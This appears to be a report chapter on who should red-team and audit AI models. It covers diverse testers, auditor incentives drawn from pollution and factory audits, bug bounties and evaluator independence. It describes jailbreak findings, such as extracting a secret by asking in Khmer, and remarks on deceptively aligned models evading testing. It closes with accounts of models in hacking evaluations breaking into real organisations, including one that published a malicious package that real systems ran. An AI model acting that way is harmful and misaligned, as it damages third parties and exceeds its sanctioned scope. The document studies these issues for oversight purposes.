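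People may disagree because one of them noticed something the others missed, or because they all noticed it but care about it to different degrees. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) found signs of both. Participants read conversations in which someone had tried to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group. Readers who belonged to that group thought the chatbot had broken the rules in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for other readers. (The paper's text gives 30% for other readers, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) The difference was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not statistically significant for stereotypes.

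Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Other readers seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. If a group member recognises an allusion that others miss, she has found a failure and can probably convince them by explaining it. But if everyone understands the remark and she finds it worse than they do, they disagree about what should count as a failure, and an explanation may not settle it. When two readers' ratings were far apart, Weidinger and colleagues showed both readers' reasons to a third reader, who gave another rating, and kept all three ratings. This is better than a majority vote because it preserves the reason for the disagreement.

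### Trying different things

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether red teamers' backgrounds affect their search for flaws. Their 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, following instructions that a program assembled at random. The instructions named a rule to break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target. Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks, and non-members carried out the rest. The researchers expected members to know the relevant stereotypes better and therefore attack more realistically.

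Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and non-members in 29%. When the researchers counted any broken rule, the rates were 41% for members and 35% for non-members. Neither difference was statistically significant.

This is the best available evidence on how background affects the search for failures, and it doesn't support the idea that people are better at attacking a model on subjects that concern their own group. But members and non-members could have had similar success rates while finding different failures, as the code readers and testers did in the railway software experiment. The instructions also specified whom to target, so background couldn't influence that choice. All the participants lived in the US and worked in English, so the study couldn't detect any benefit from knowing another language or country.

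The instructions made a large difference to what people tested. Weidinger and colleagues compared about 4,000 of their STAR conversations with similar numbers from two exercises with more open-ended instructions, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. When they sorted all the conversations by topic, gender and racial bias included 1,013 from STAR, 140 from Anthropic and 45 from DEF CON. An organiser can therefore get testers to cover a particular group by asking them to, but only if the organiser has thought of that group.

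Local experts can help decide which biases to test for. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority organised a red-teaming challenge with Humane Intelligence in late 2024. According to the agency's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested four models for cultural bias. Before the event, they chose the kinds of bias that mattered most in each country. India's list included caste, and South Korea's included physical appearance.

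The experts tested the models in English and in a language of their own region, acting as ordinary users rather than attackers. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of their 2,209 submissions as cases of bias, and 86% of those had taken only one prompt. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well. In a later online round, 308 people from seven countries made 3,104 submissions, and annotators accepted 1,887.

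IMDA doesn't describe a comparison group of people from elsewhere who tried the same tasks, so we can't tell from these totals how many of the failures only local people would have found. IMDA reports that 69% of the successes were in regional languages and 31% in English, and suggests that safeguards may be weaker outside English. But these are shares of the successes, not success rates. If 69% of the attempts were also in regional languages, the safeguards worked equally well in both. IMDA acknowledges that the participants' language skills also influenced the result.

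A second challenge gives better evidence that language matters. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how over 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected information from simulated AI apps. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract the information in English, but in Khmer the same app revealed it immediately when asked whether it knew any special words. Practice may explain some of the difference if the participant tried English first, and one example can't show how common such failures are. However, GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that the full findings also point to greater weakness in regional languages than in English.

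A leaked secret is also easier to verify than bias, because the participant either obtained it or didn't. Someone who knows no Khmer might find the same failure with translation software, but they would have to think of trying Khmer and might not recognise a useful reply. Speaking a language is as much a skill as part of someone's background, and someone who speaks it can find failures that the existing team would almost certainly miss.

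Other cultural knowledge may help in the same way. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round of a public contest in which participants looked for innocent-sounding prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. A prompt about people eating fried chicken and watermelon led to racist images of Black people. Other participants asked for a Jew eating a cheeseburger or a Muslim drinking alcohol. A person has to know the stereotype or the religious rule to think of these prompts.

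The contest had no comparison group, and the organisers didn't ask participants about their backgrounds. Website statistics suggest that about 57.5% were in North America and almost none in Africa. Of the 214 people who tried the system, only 88 submitted anything, and one of them supplied about 37% of the submissions. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) reports that the contest produced 6,105 prompts over four rounds, of which 3,748 were distinct. The examples show that cultural knowledge can help people find a failure, but these totals don't show whether a more varied crowd would have found more.

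### Would a representative panel find more serious failures?

Adversarial Nibbler seems at first to support the stronger claim that a panel representing the public would find more serious failures than the specialists developers normally use. Five professional raters with safety training checked each first-round submission and rarely agreed with participants about bias.

| Type of harm | Images participants reported | Images at least one rater put in this category | Images at least three of the five did |
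|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |

The raters classified the images themselves, so numbers in the same row may not cover the same images. But a developer that acted only on what most raters confirmed would have ignored nearly all the reports of bias. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds and experiences explain the gap, and acknowledge that the raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. Participants also had little reason to hold back doubtful images, since their scores rose when raters agreed with them and didn't fall when raters disagreed.

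Rastogi and colleagues took the 1,000 images in DIVE from this contest, so they could compare their diverse raters with the professional ones. They also ran two automated safety classifiers. The professional raters' majority and both classifiers passed 307 of the 450 bias images as safe. Judged by the diverse raters' most common score, all three missed a large share of the harmful bias images. The professional raters and one of the classifiers did better on violent and explicit images.

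However, the selection of images helped produce this result. Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to images that the original participant and exactly two of the five professional raters had called unsafe, then to images that only one professional rater had called unsafe. In both cases, most of the professional raters had voted safe, so they were bound to look lenient on this sample. The classifiers played no part in the selection, so their poor results on bias are harder to dismiss. Rastogi and colleagues also didn't know the professional raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of identity from the effect of training in a safety policy.

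In DICES, Aroyo and colleagues found the opposite when they compared the majority verdict of their diverse raters with that of in-house safety experts. In 30% of the 350 conversations, or about 105, the experts judged the conversation unsafe and the diverse majority judged it safe. The reverse happened in only 4%, or about 14. Replacing the experts with the diverse panel would therefore have lost the developer far more warnings than it gained. Adding the panel to the experts would have flagged about 14 more conversations for review.

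The experts may have flagged more because they wrote the raters' guidelines and knew all the rules, including some that the public might not care about, such as a ban on promoting brands. Majority voting also hides disagreement. Suppose a panel of 100 people represents the population and includes 20 members of a minority. If 15 of those 20 recognise an insult and nobody else does, the panel votes 85 to 15 that the output is safe. The minority members alone would have voted 15 to 5 that it is unsafe.

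A representative panel may not include anyone who can spot a particular failure. If 1% of the population speaks a language, a random panel of 50 has about a 40% chance of including a speaker. Rastogi and colleagues avoided this problem for the groups they studied by recruiting similar numbers from each, whatever its share of the population. A developer looking for failures should choose people who know about the harms it is worried about, and recruit more of them where a failure would do more damage.

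When a diverse panel flags more outputs, these studies don't show that the extra ones are more serious. The case for varied backgrounds is most convincing for bias and insults, because the people affected may notice what others overlook. It is also plausible for dangerous advice in languages that the developer's staff don't speak. A chatbot that responds well to a suicidal user in English might respond badly in Khmer, which would matter more than most insults.

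A challenger's language, culture or identity seems much less relevant to testing whether a model can help someone make a virus more dangerous. A virologist has to judge whether the model's instructions would work, and a public vote could not replace that judgment. A Khmer speaker could still help if the model refused the request in English but answered it in Khmer, though the virologist would have to check the translated answer.

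There is even less reason to expect a representative panel to discover that a model has a hidden objective. Spelda and Stritecky warn in *Security practices in AI development* that a deceptively aligned model, which only appears to share its developer's aims, will break its rules however much red teaming it undergoes before release. Looking for such a model takes technical skill and probably access to more than its replies. Developers also can't count on a general benefit from mixing backgrounds, since the meta-analyses of teamwork found at most a very small average link between demographic diversity and performance.

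### The public's right to take part

Another argument for involving the public holds even if doing so doesn't uncover more failures. Somebody has to decide what counts as a failure, and if only the developer's staff and contractors decide, the people who will live with the results have no say. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They ask whose interests red teaming protects, who gets to define bad behaviour by a model, and whether the public is something to protect or a resource for companies to use.

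Weidinger and colleagues similarly suggest that a group's own members have a more legitimate claim to judge what is offensive to them. Spelda and Stritecky apply this argument to training as well as testing. Developers train models on people's preferences between possible answers, and there is evidence that these preferences represent only some social groups.

This argument would still hold if the public found nothing new. Suppose ten specialists and a panel of 500 citizens examined a chatbot and listed the same failures. The developer would still have learned that the public shared its idea of a failure. If the panel had disagreed with the specialists, the developer would have had to decide whose standards to follow, which is a political as well as a technical question. As Singh and colleagues point out, public events also teach people how AI models can fail. This is useful even if the developer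 already knew about every failure.

But taking part doesn't necessarily give people any power. Singh and colleagues object that public events let people test only systems that companies have already built. A participant can report an offensive answer but can't decide what the system is for or whether the company should release it. A company could use a well-attended event to make a product look accountable without changing anything. Singh and colleagues want the public to have a role while developers are still designing the system. The workshops before Singapore's first challenge partly met this aim by letting participants define the biases they would test for, although the models already existed.

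Whom to invite also depends on the purpose. Adversarial Nibbler advertised mainly to academics and held events at universities including Harvard and Carnegie Mellon. This is a reasonable way to find inventive testers, but they have no authority to speak for the public. A developer might hire five skilled Khmer speakers to find failures in Khmer. If it is deciding what its chatbot should say about religion, it would do better to consult a representative panel, including people who have never tried to break a chatbot, and to explain publicly what it did with their advice.

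## How much depends on who chooses and pays the challengers?

Challengers who find a failure may have a reason not to report it, whatever their skills and backgrounds. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one, a practice known as opinion shopping. An auditor who wants more work from the developer may tone down a finding or avoid looking hard for failures. Measuring how often this happens requires someone to check the auditor's work, which is easier with factory pollution than with an AI model.

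### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must have an environmental audit every year. Many hire and pay a private audit firm, which visits three times to measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases and sends the results to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

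Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 plants around two cities. They randomly assigned about half to the new system, while the others went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- Random assignment: the researchers gave each plant an auditor, and the plant had to use that one.
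- Central payment: a common pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant, compared with the average of about 24,000 that the other plants reported paying.
- Back-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- Bonuses for accuracy: in the second year only, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

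Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the ordinary system. Auditors there had reported that 84.5% of readings were within the legal limit, but according to the back-checks only 55.7% were, a gap of 28.8 percentage points. Under the new system, the gap was 5.4 points, about 80% smaller.

The auditors were still not completely honest under the new system. Under the ordinary system, 73% of their readings for airborne particles were just below the limit, where they would look compliant without looking suspicious, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Under the new system, the figures were 39% and 14%.

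About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution and among the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

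The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More accurate audits therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, but gave the others much less reason to do so.

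The new system didn't give any plant extra auditors, and some audit firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings with back-checks, the improvement was less certain (p = 0.12), but that comparison used far fewer readings. Auditors with the same training and equipment seem to have reported many more violations once doing so was in their financial interest.

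### Which part of the package worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees, back-checks and bonuses as a package, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from each. They had too few plants to test each part separately.

They also doubt that some parts would work alone. Even with a central pool, plants that could still choose their auditors could shop for lenient ones. If nobody checked the readings, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing results. If the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit, even a randomly assigned auditor would have to skip some of the work.

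The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. When the bonuses began, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported more accurately after a surprise back-check at one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could explain the changes. But both suggest that checking auditors' work and rewarding accuracy help, beyond the effect of changing who pays.

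An AI developer could copy the back-checks by having a second team rerun a random sample of the first team's tests. This would catch an auditor who misreported results or never ran the tests, but not one who honestly ran a badly designed test, because the second team would get the same misleading result. Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit and a standard measurement method for each pollutant, whereas AI auditors often have to work out what to look for. Better incentives can make AI auditors search harder and report what they find, but can't give them skills they lack.

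### Who paid, and who was on the team?

Data on factory working conditions let researchers compare the effects of payment and team composition. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits by one large company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, blocked emergency exits and pay below the minimum wage, and reported an average of 6.5 per audit.

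| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The brand buying the goods paid, instead of the factory or its agent | about 9% more |
| Nobody on the team had audited the factory before | about 4% more |
| The best-trained member had taken seven more training courses | about 15% more |
| The team was all female instead of all male | about 5% more |
| The team was mixed instead of all male | about 7% more |

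In these audits, who paid mattered about as much as who was on the team. Payment had a slightly larger effect than gender, but several extra training courses could have a larger effect than either. A graduate degree had no significant effect.

The gender results suggest that having at least one woman on the team helped, but they don't show that diversity itself did. Mixed teams reported only slightly more violations than all-female teams, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Auditors whom Short and colleagues interviewed said most of the workers were women, who spoke more openly to female auditors. If that is the reason, the benefit came from a match between auditors and the people they needed to talk to, and may not carry over to a team testing a chatbot.

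Larger teams also reported more violations, but the company sent them to larger and more complex factories, which probably had more violations to find. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about the effect of team size.

The effect of payment was much larger in Gujarat. Over the two years, auditors there reported 17% of readings as violations under the ordinary system and 32% under the new one, an increase of almost 90%. The equivalent increase in the factory data was 9% when the brand paid.

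Several differences between the studies could explain this. In Gujarat, the plants lost control over both payment and the choice of auditor, fees nearly doubled, and someone checked the results. Gujarat's ordinary system was also so unreliable that it had a lot of room to improve. In the factory audits, the same company worked for the brand whoever paid, so it had a reason to satisfy the brand even when the factory paid. A developer that has someone else pay its auditor but changes nothing else should therefore expect an effect closer to 9% than to 90%.

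The factory figures are also less trustworthy because neither the auditors nor the payers were assigned at random. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, which rules out lasting differences between factories, and adjusted for the number of earlier audits. They were also told that the company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability. Even so, a factory might have changed in some other way between audits. The data also contain no back-checks, so a team that reported more violations may have been more thorough or just stricter about minor ones.

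### Does a higher bounty buy more findings?

A bug bounty pays only for valid flaws, which gives challengers almost the opposite incentive to an auditor who wants to please a client. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) estimated how much the size of the payment matters, using over 3,800 monthly records of programmes on HackerOne from August 2014 to January 2020.

They found that a 1% increase in the bounty typically brought only 0.1% to 0.2% more valid reports. If that holds for larger increases, doubling the bounty would bring 7% to 15% more. Suppose a company receives 100 valid reports a year and pays $800 for each, the median bounty on HackerOne. Doubling the bounty to $1,600 would bring it between 107 and 115 reports and raise its total bill from $80,000 to between $171,000 and $184,000. Each additional report would cost roughly $7,000 to $13,000, because the company would also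 pay twice as much for the 100 it would have received anyway.

This would be poor value for minor flaws in a shopping website, but cheap for a reliable way to get weapon instructions from an AI model. Sridhar and Ng had no data on how severe the flaws were or how much software each programme covered, and they acknowledge that these gaps could bias their estimates. Higher bounties might persuade skilled researchers to spend weeks looking for a serious flaw instead of reporting several easy ones, in which case the number of reports would understate the benefit.

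They conclude that researchers are largely motivated by things other than money. Some want recognition from other hackers or hope to impress an employer. This is good news for companies that can't afford large bounties, although it doesn't show that they could pay nothing. It is also good news for HackerOne, which employed Ng and benefits when more companies start programmes. It would therefore be useful for researchers with no stake in the business to repeat the study.

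AI developers may get more findings by removing the threat of legal action. In a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers, nearly a quarter said they had not reported a flaw because the company had no policy on reporting flaws and they feared legal action. An AI developer could promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith, which would cost much less than doubling its bounties.

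Companies can also choose who takes part in a bounty. Sridhar and Ng report that 79% of HackerOne programmes were private, open only to invited researchers. Public programmes attracted 3.5 times as many researchers on average, but about ten times as many invalid reports. A private programme therefore saves a lot of checking, but it lets the company leave out researchers who might embarrass it or whom it has never heard of.

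### Who pays AI evaluators?

Many AI evaluators are in a similar position to Gujarat's auditors under the ordinary system. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan notes that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess. She says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The incentive she describes is real, but this is a second-hand account from a politician who wants stricter rules, and it doesn't show that anyone has hidden a finding.

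Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, explain why evaluators accept developers' money despite this. Many evaluators are small organisations, and demand for their work is growing faster than their other sources of income. Philanthropic donations have helped, but they are unpredictable and too small to pay for all the assessments that governments and the public want. An evaluator that refuses developers' money may therefore have to assess fewer models or hire fewer specialists.

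The main reason to refuse a company's money is that even an honest evaluator becomes less believable when its income depends on the company it assesses. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. They also mention less obvious ties, such as evaluators' staff owning shares in an AI company where they used to work, or hoping to work for one later.

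Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because it still needs the developer's permission to examine unreleased models or confidential documents. A developer can punish criticism by withdrawing that permission. This doesn't always happen. METR published its objections to Anthropic's report on sabotage and later reviewed another of the company's risk reports. But METR is unusually well known, and a new evaluator might reasonably worry that one harsh report would end its access.

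### Would a common fund help?

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for the largest companies in mid-2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Jefferson Public Radio reports that a policy expert at the Federation of American Scientists supports pooling money from companies and governments, and that Anthropic has also endorsed the idea of pooled payment.

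Such a fund would prevent a single developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator with more work, but it would copy only part of the Gujarat system. The money there came from a pool the researchers had raised for the study, not from the plants, and the researchers assigned the auditors at random. If AI companies contributed voluntarily, they could threaten to stop when the fund's evaluators became too critical. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the initial money, which could give developers influence over the fund from the start. A compulsory fee would reduce this risk. The fund could also pay for back-checks, which seem to have been important in Gujarat.

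Koivula and Tlaie would also, after a set period, replace evaluators who work with a single company. The factory data support this only weakly, since teams with a returning member reported 4% fewer violations. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to understand a client, as is likely with AI. A fund could choose qualified evaluators at random and keep each one in place for several years, without letting the developer decide whether to renew the contract.

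Strict independence rules may leave too few qualified evaluators. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, warns that demand for evaluators who are both capable and fully independent could exceed the supply. One AI company told the agency that talent is concentrated inside private AI labs. Suppose an evaluator with close ties to a developer finds 60% of the serious failures but reports only half of them, so the audit reveals 30%. A fully independent but less experienced evaluator finds 40% and reports 95% of them, revealing 38%. If better incentives led the first evaluator to report 80% of its findings, it would reveal 48% and be the better choice. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to think this is possible, because the same firms reported much more truthfully after the audit system changed.

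### What the law leaves to the audited company

California has started by regulating evaluators. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and another that creates a registry of evaluators. A group of experts is due to advise him in November on whether to require the most advanced developers to have evaluators working inside the company, and whether to define an adequate audit.

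These laws may keep out incompetent evaluators, but Gujarat already had certified auditors and limits on how long they could work for a plant. Its auditors still misreported many readings, because the plants chose and paid them and nobody regularly checked their work. Some commenters to NTIA likewise warned that an AI auditor can meet every formal test of independence and still be influenced by whoever pays.

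More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter calling for standards to address some of these problems. They want AI companies to use evaluators who fully control what they publish and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggest giving several groups access to the same systems. An evaluator who knows that another group may publish a different result has more reason to report accurately, as Gujarat's auditors had when they knew that someone might repeat their measurements.

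Compulsory audits also have a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Assessors can then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools gives the audited company even more discretion. The employer arranges the audit and must also judge whether the law covers its software, so an employer that expects an embarrassing result has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply. If an employer publishes no audit, job applicants can't easily tell whether it broke the law or was never subject to it.

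Something similar may have happened in Gujarat. Each year, 26% to 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit report, some because they had closed or claimed to be exempt, and others because they chose to risk a penalty. Among the plants that filed, the new system's effect on pollution was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the dirtiest plants under the ordinary system tended not to file. Paying AI evaluators from a common fund would not solve this problem if developers could still choose which of their models were audited.

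## Can adding auditors make oversight worse?

Adding auditors can make oversight much stricter or much weaker, depending on whether the developer must act on every refusal or can use only the most favourable opinion. Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of approving an unsafe model, and they judge independently. With a single auditor whose verdict is final, the model gets through 30% of the time. If the developer hires four auditors and needs approval from all of them, it gets through only 0.8% of the time (0.3^4). If the developer needs just one approval and can ask all four, it gets through 76% of the time (1 − 0.7^4). Real auditors tend to make the same mistakes, which would bring both four-auditor figures closer to 30%.

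### Replacing an auditor who says no

In June 2018, the German inspection company TÜV SÜD signed off on an audit of a dam that held back mining waste near Brumadinho, Brazil. That September, the dam's owner, Vale, hired a different firm, Tractebel, to certify that it was stable. According to the Brazilian authorities, cited in Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught*, Tractebel's inspectors refused, and Vale went back to TÜV SÜD, which certified the dam. Four months later, the dam collapsed and killed almost 250 people, according to Reuters' *TÜV SÜD pulls out of dam safety checks after Brazil disaster*.

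Prosecutors alleged that Vale had replaced reluctant auditors more than once (Insurance Journal, 2019). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says that TÜV SÜD's staff saw that the dam was less stable than required and switched to a faulty calculation method. TÜV SÜD replied that its declaration described the dam's condition at the time. In May 2026, Munich prosecutors expected their investigation to continue until the end of the year or early 2027.

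If the Brazilian authorities are right, a second auditor gave a correct warning, but it was useless because Vale was free to replace that auditor. If the regulator had received both firms' conclusions, their disagreement would have been a good reason to inspect the dam.

Auditors may also become more lenient in advance, to avoid losing clients. Credit ratings offer a way to test this, because corporate borrowers usually pay the agencies that rate them. Moody's and S&P dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew large enough to compete. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew, the other two agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

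But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. Competition among auditors therefore doesn't always lower standards, and concern for their reputations may keep them strict. The evidence that clients sometimes dismiss strict auditors is stronger than the evidence that a third competitor makes all auditors lenient.

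Regulators can reduce the temptation. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt ratings, found that regulatory pressure on the agencies weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for market share. Gujarat's experiment went further by taking the choice of auditor away from the client. TÜV SÜD stopped assessing dams after Brumadinho, but mining companies could still choose among the remaining certifiers.

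AI developers have similar freedom. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators who work without uniform rules and have much less power than the companies they assess. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could fulfil such a pledge by trying several evaluators and naming the most agreeable, unless it also had to disclose every evaluator it approached.

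### Leaving the work to someone else

Auditors may also do less when they know somebody else is checking the same thing. In a joint audit, two firms examine a company's accounts and sign one opinion. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, used a theoretical model to show that free riding can make a joint audit by a large firm and a small one produce less precise evidence than a single audit.

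For a simplified example, suppose an auditor can find a serious failure with probability p by spending $500,000 × p² on the work. Missing it costs the auditor $800,000 in penalties and lost business. An auditor working alone does best to choose p = 0.8, because any further work would cost more than it saves. Now suppose that two auditors share the job, and split the $800,000 equally if both miss the failure. Each does best to choose

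p = 0.4 × (1 − the other auditor's p)

Both auditors therefore choose about 0.29, and at least one of them finds the failure 49% of the time, much less often than a single auditor working alone.

If each auditor had to pay the full $800,000, the chance of finding the failure would rise to 69%, which is still lower than with one auditor. But if the penalty were only $300,000, a lone auditor would find the failure 30% of the time, and two who each had to pay in full would find it 41% of the time. A second auditor is therefore more useful when the first has little reason to work hard, provided that they don't split the penalty.

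Until 2005, Denmark required listed companies to have joint audits, in which two firms audit the same accounts. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, found that joint audits had cost companies more without a detectable improvement in quality. They measured quality by abnormal accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that neither its cash flow nor its normal business explains. Abnormal accruals are only a rough sign of manipulated accounts, so the second firm may have prevented errors that this measure can't detect. The Danish evidence suggests that a second auditor can be poor value, but not that adding one makes audits worse.

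France still requires many companies to have joint audits. Under its standards, the two firms must divide the work fairly evenly and review each other's part. This division makes it easier to see who did what, but only one firm examines each part in detail. AI developers could instead have two evaluators work separately and publish separate reports, so that each is accountable for its own work.

Adding entrants to a contest discourages effort for a different reason, which is that each has less chance of winning. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied thousands of software contests and found that more competitors reduced the average contestant's effort but made an exceptionally good solution more likely. The loss of effort mattered more on problems with a fairly clear route to a solution, while larger fields produced better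 winning entries on more uncertain problems.

Suppose that when a crowd grows from 10 people to 50, everyone tries less hard, and each person's chance of finding an obscure flaw falls from 5% to 3%. The chance that at least one person finds it still rises from 40% to 78%. But if the flaw is routine and each of the first ten people has a 60% chance of finding it, they will almost certainly find it without the other 40. A developer could therefore assign the standard tests to a few people, hold each of them accountable for the results, and open the search for unfamiliar failures to a crowd.

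### More reports than anyone can check

Large crowds can still do harm if they send more reports than the developer can read. A small team maintains curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. In January 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the project would stop paying bug bounties at the end of the month. The team had been receiving many invalid reports, including plausible-looking ones generated with AI. People can generate a report in a few minutes, but someone who knows the program has to read it carefully enough to rule out a real flaw.

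Suppose a team can check 20 reports a week. It receives 20, three of which are valid, and fixes all three flaws. The bounty then attracts a larger crowd, which sends 100 reports a week, five of them valid. If the team can't tell in advance which are valid, it checks 20 at random and finds one valid report on average, so it fixes fewer flaws than before even though the crowd found more.

Duplicates and false alarms were a problem before AI could write reports. Researchers had to discard more than half of the student testers' reports on OpenMRS, and public programmes on HackerOne attracted nearly three times as many invalid reports per researcher as private ones.

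curl's remedy was to remove the reward but continue accepting reports. Sridhar and Ng's finding that higher bounties bring few extra valid reports suggests that this might not cost curl many real findings. People who send dozens of careless reports in the hope of one payment probably care more about the money. But cutting a bounty to zero may have a different effect from changing its size, and some good researchers can't afford to work for nothing.

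Private programmes avoid many bad reports but shut out capable newcomers. A developer could instead let anyone submit attacks that a computer can test automatically, and have people check only the ones that work. This wouldn't help with complaints about biased or misleading answers.

### Four developers and one evaluator

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Four developers had used the same outside evaluator, a security company called Irregular.

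| Whose models | Who ran the test | How the models got online | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular's test environment | Connection left open by mistake | Broke into three organisations' systems |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | Broke into a real website |
| Meta | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | Broke into another organisation's systems |
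| Google | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | Entered three companies' systems |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Evaluator allowed internet access | Took 19 unsanctioned actions online |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Models exploited an unknown flaw | Broke into the AI platform Hugging Face |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's statement on outside testing (2026) both name Irregular. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed Irregular had run its test too. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal OpenAI test and did not involve an outside evaluator.

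Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents its customers disclosed to one issue in a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that matched a little-known real domain, and the test environment had internet access that it should not have had. Some models searched for the fictional company and attacked the real one.

This explains OpenAI's incident at Irregular and one of Anthropic's, in which Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It also seems to explain Google's three breaches. One involved a company with the same name as the fictional one, and the other two began when Gemini searched the web for that name and found other companies' passwords.

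But the matching name doesn't explain Anthropic's other two incidents. In one, the fictional company's setup instructions included installing a software package that didn't exist. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on a real public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the other, an unreleased model couldn't reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios.

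The four developers' incidents at Irregular therefore share one fault, unintended internet access, and the matching name explains only some of them. The Record quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward objecting that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. The distinction matters in practice because giving the fictional company a different name would not have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package.

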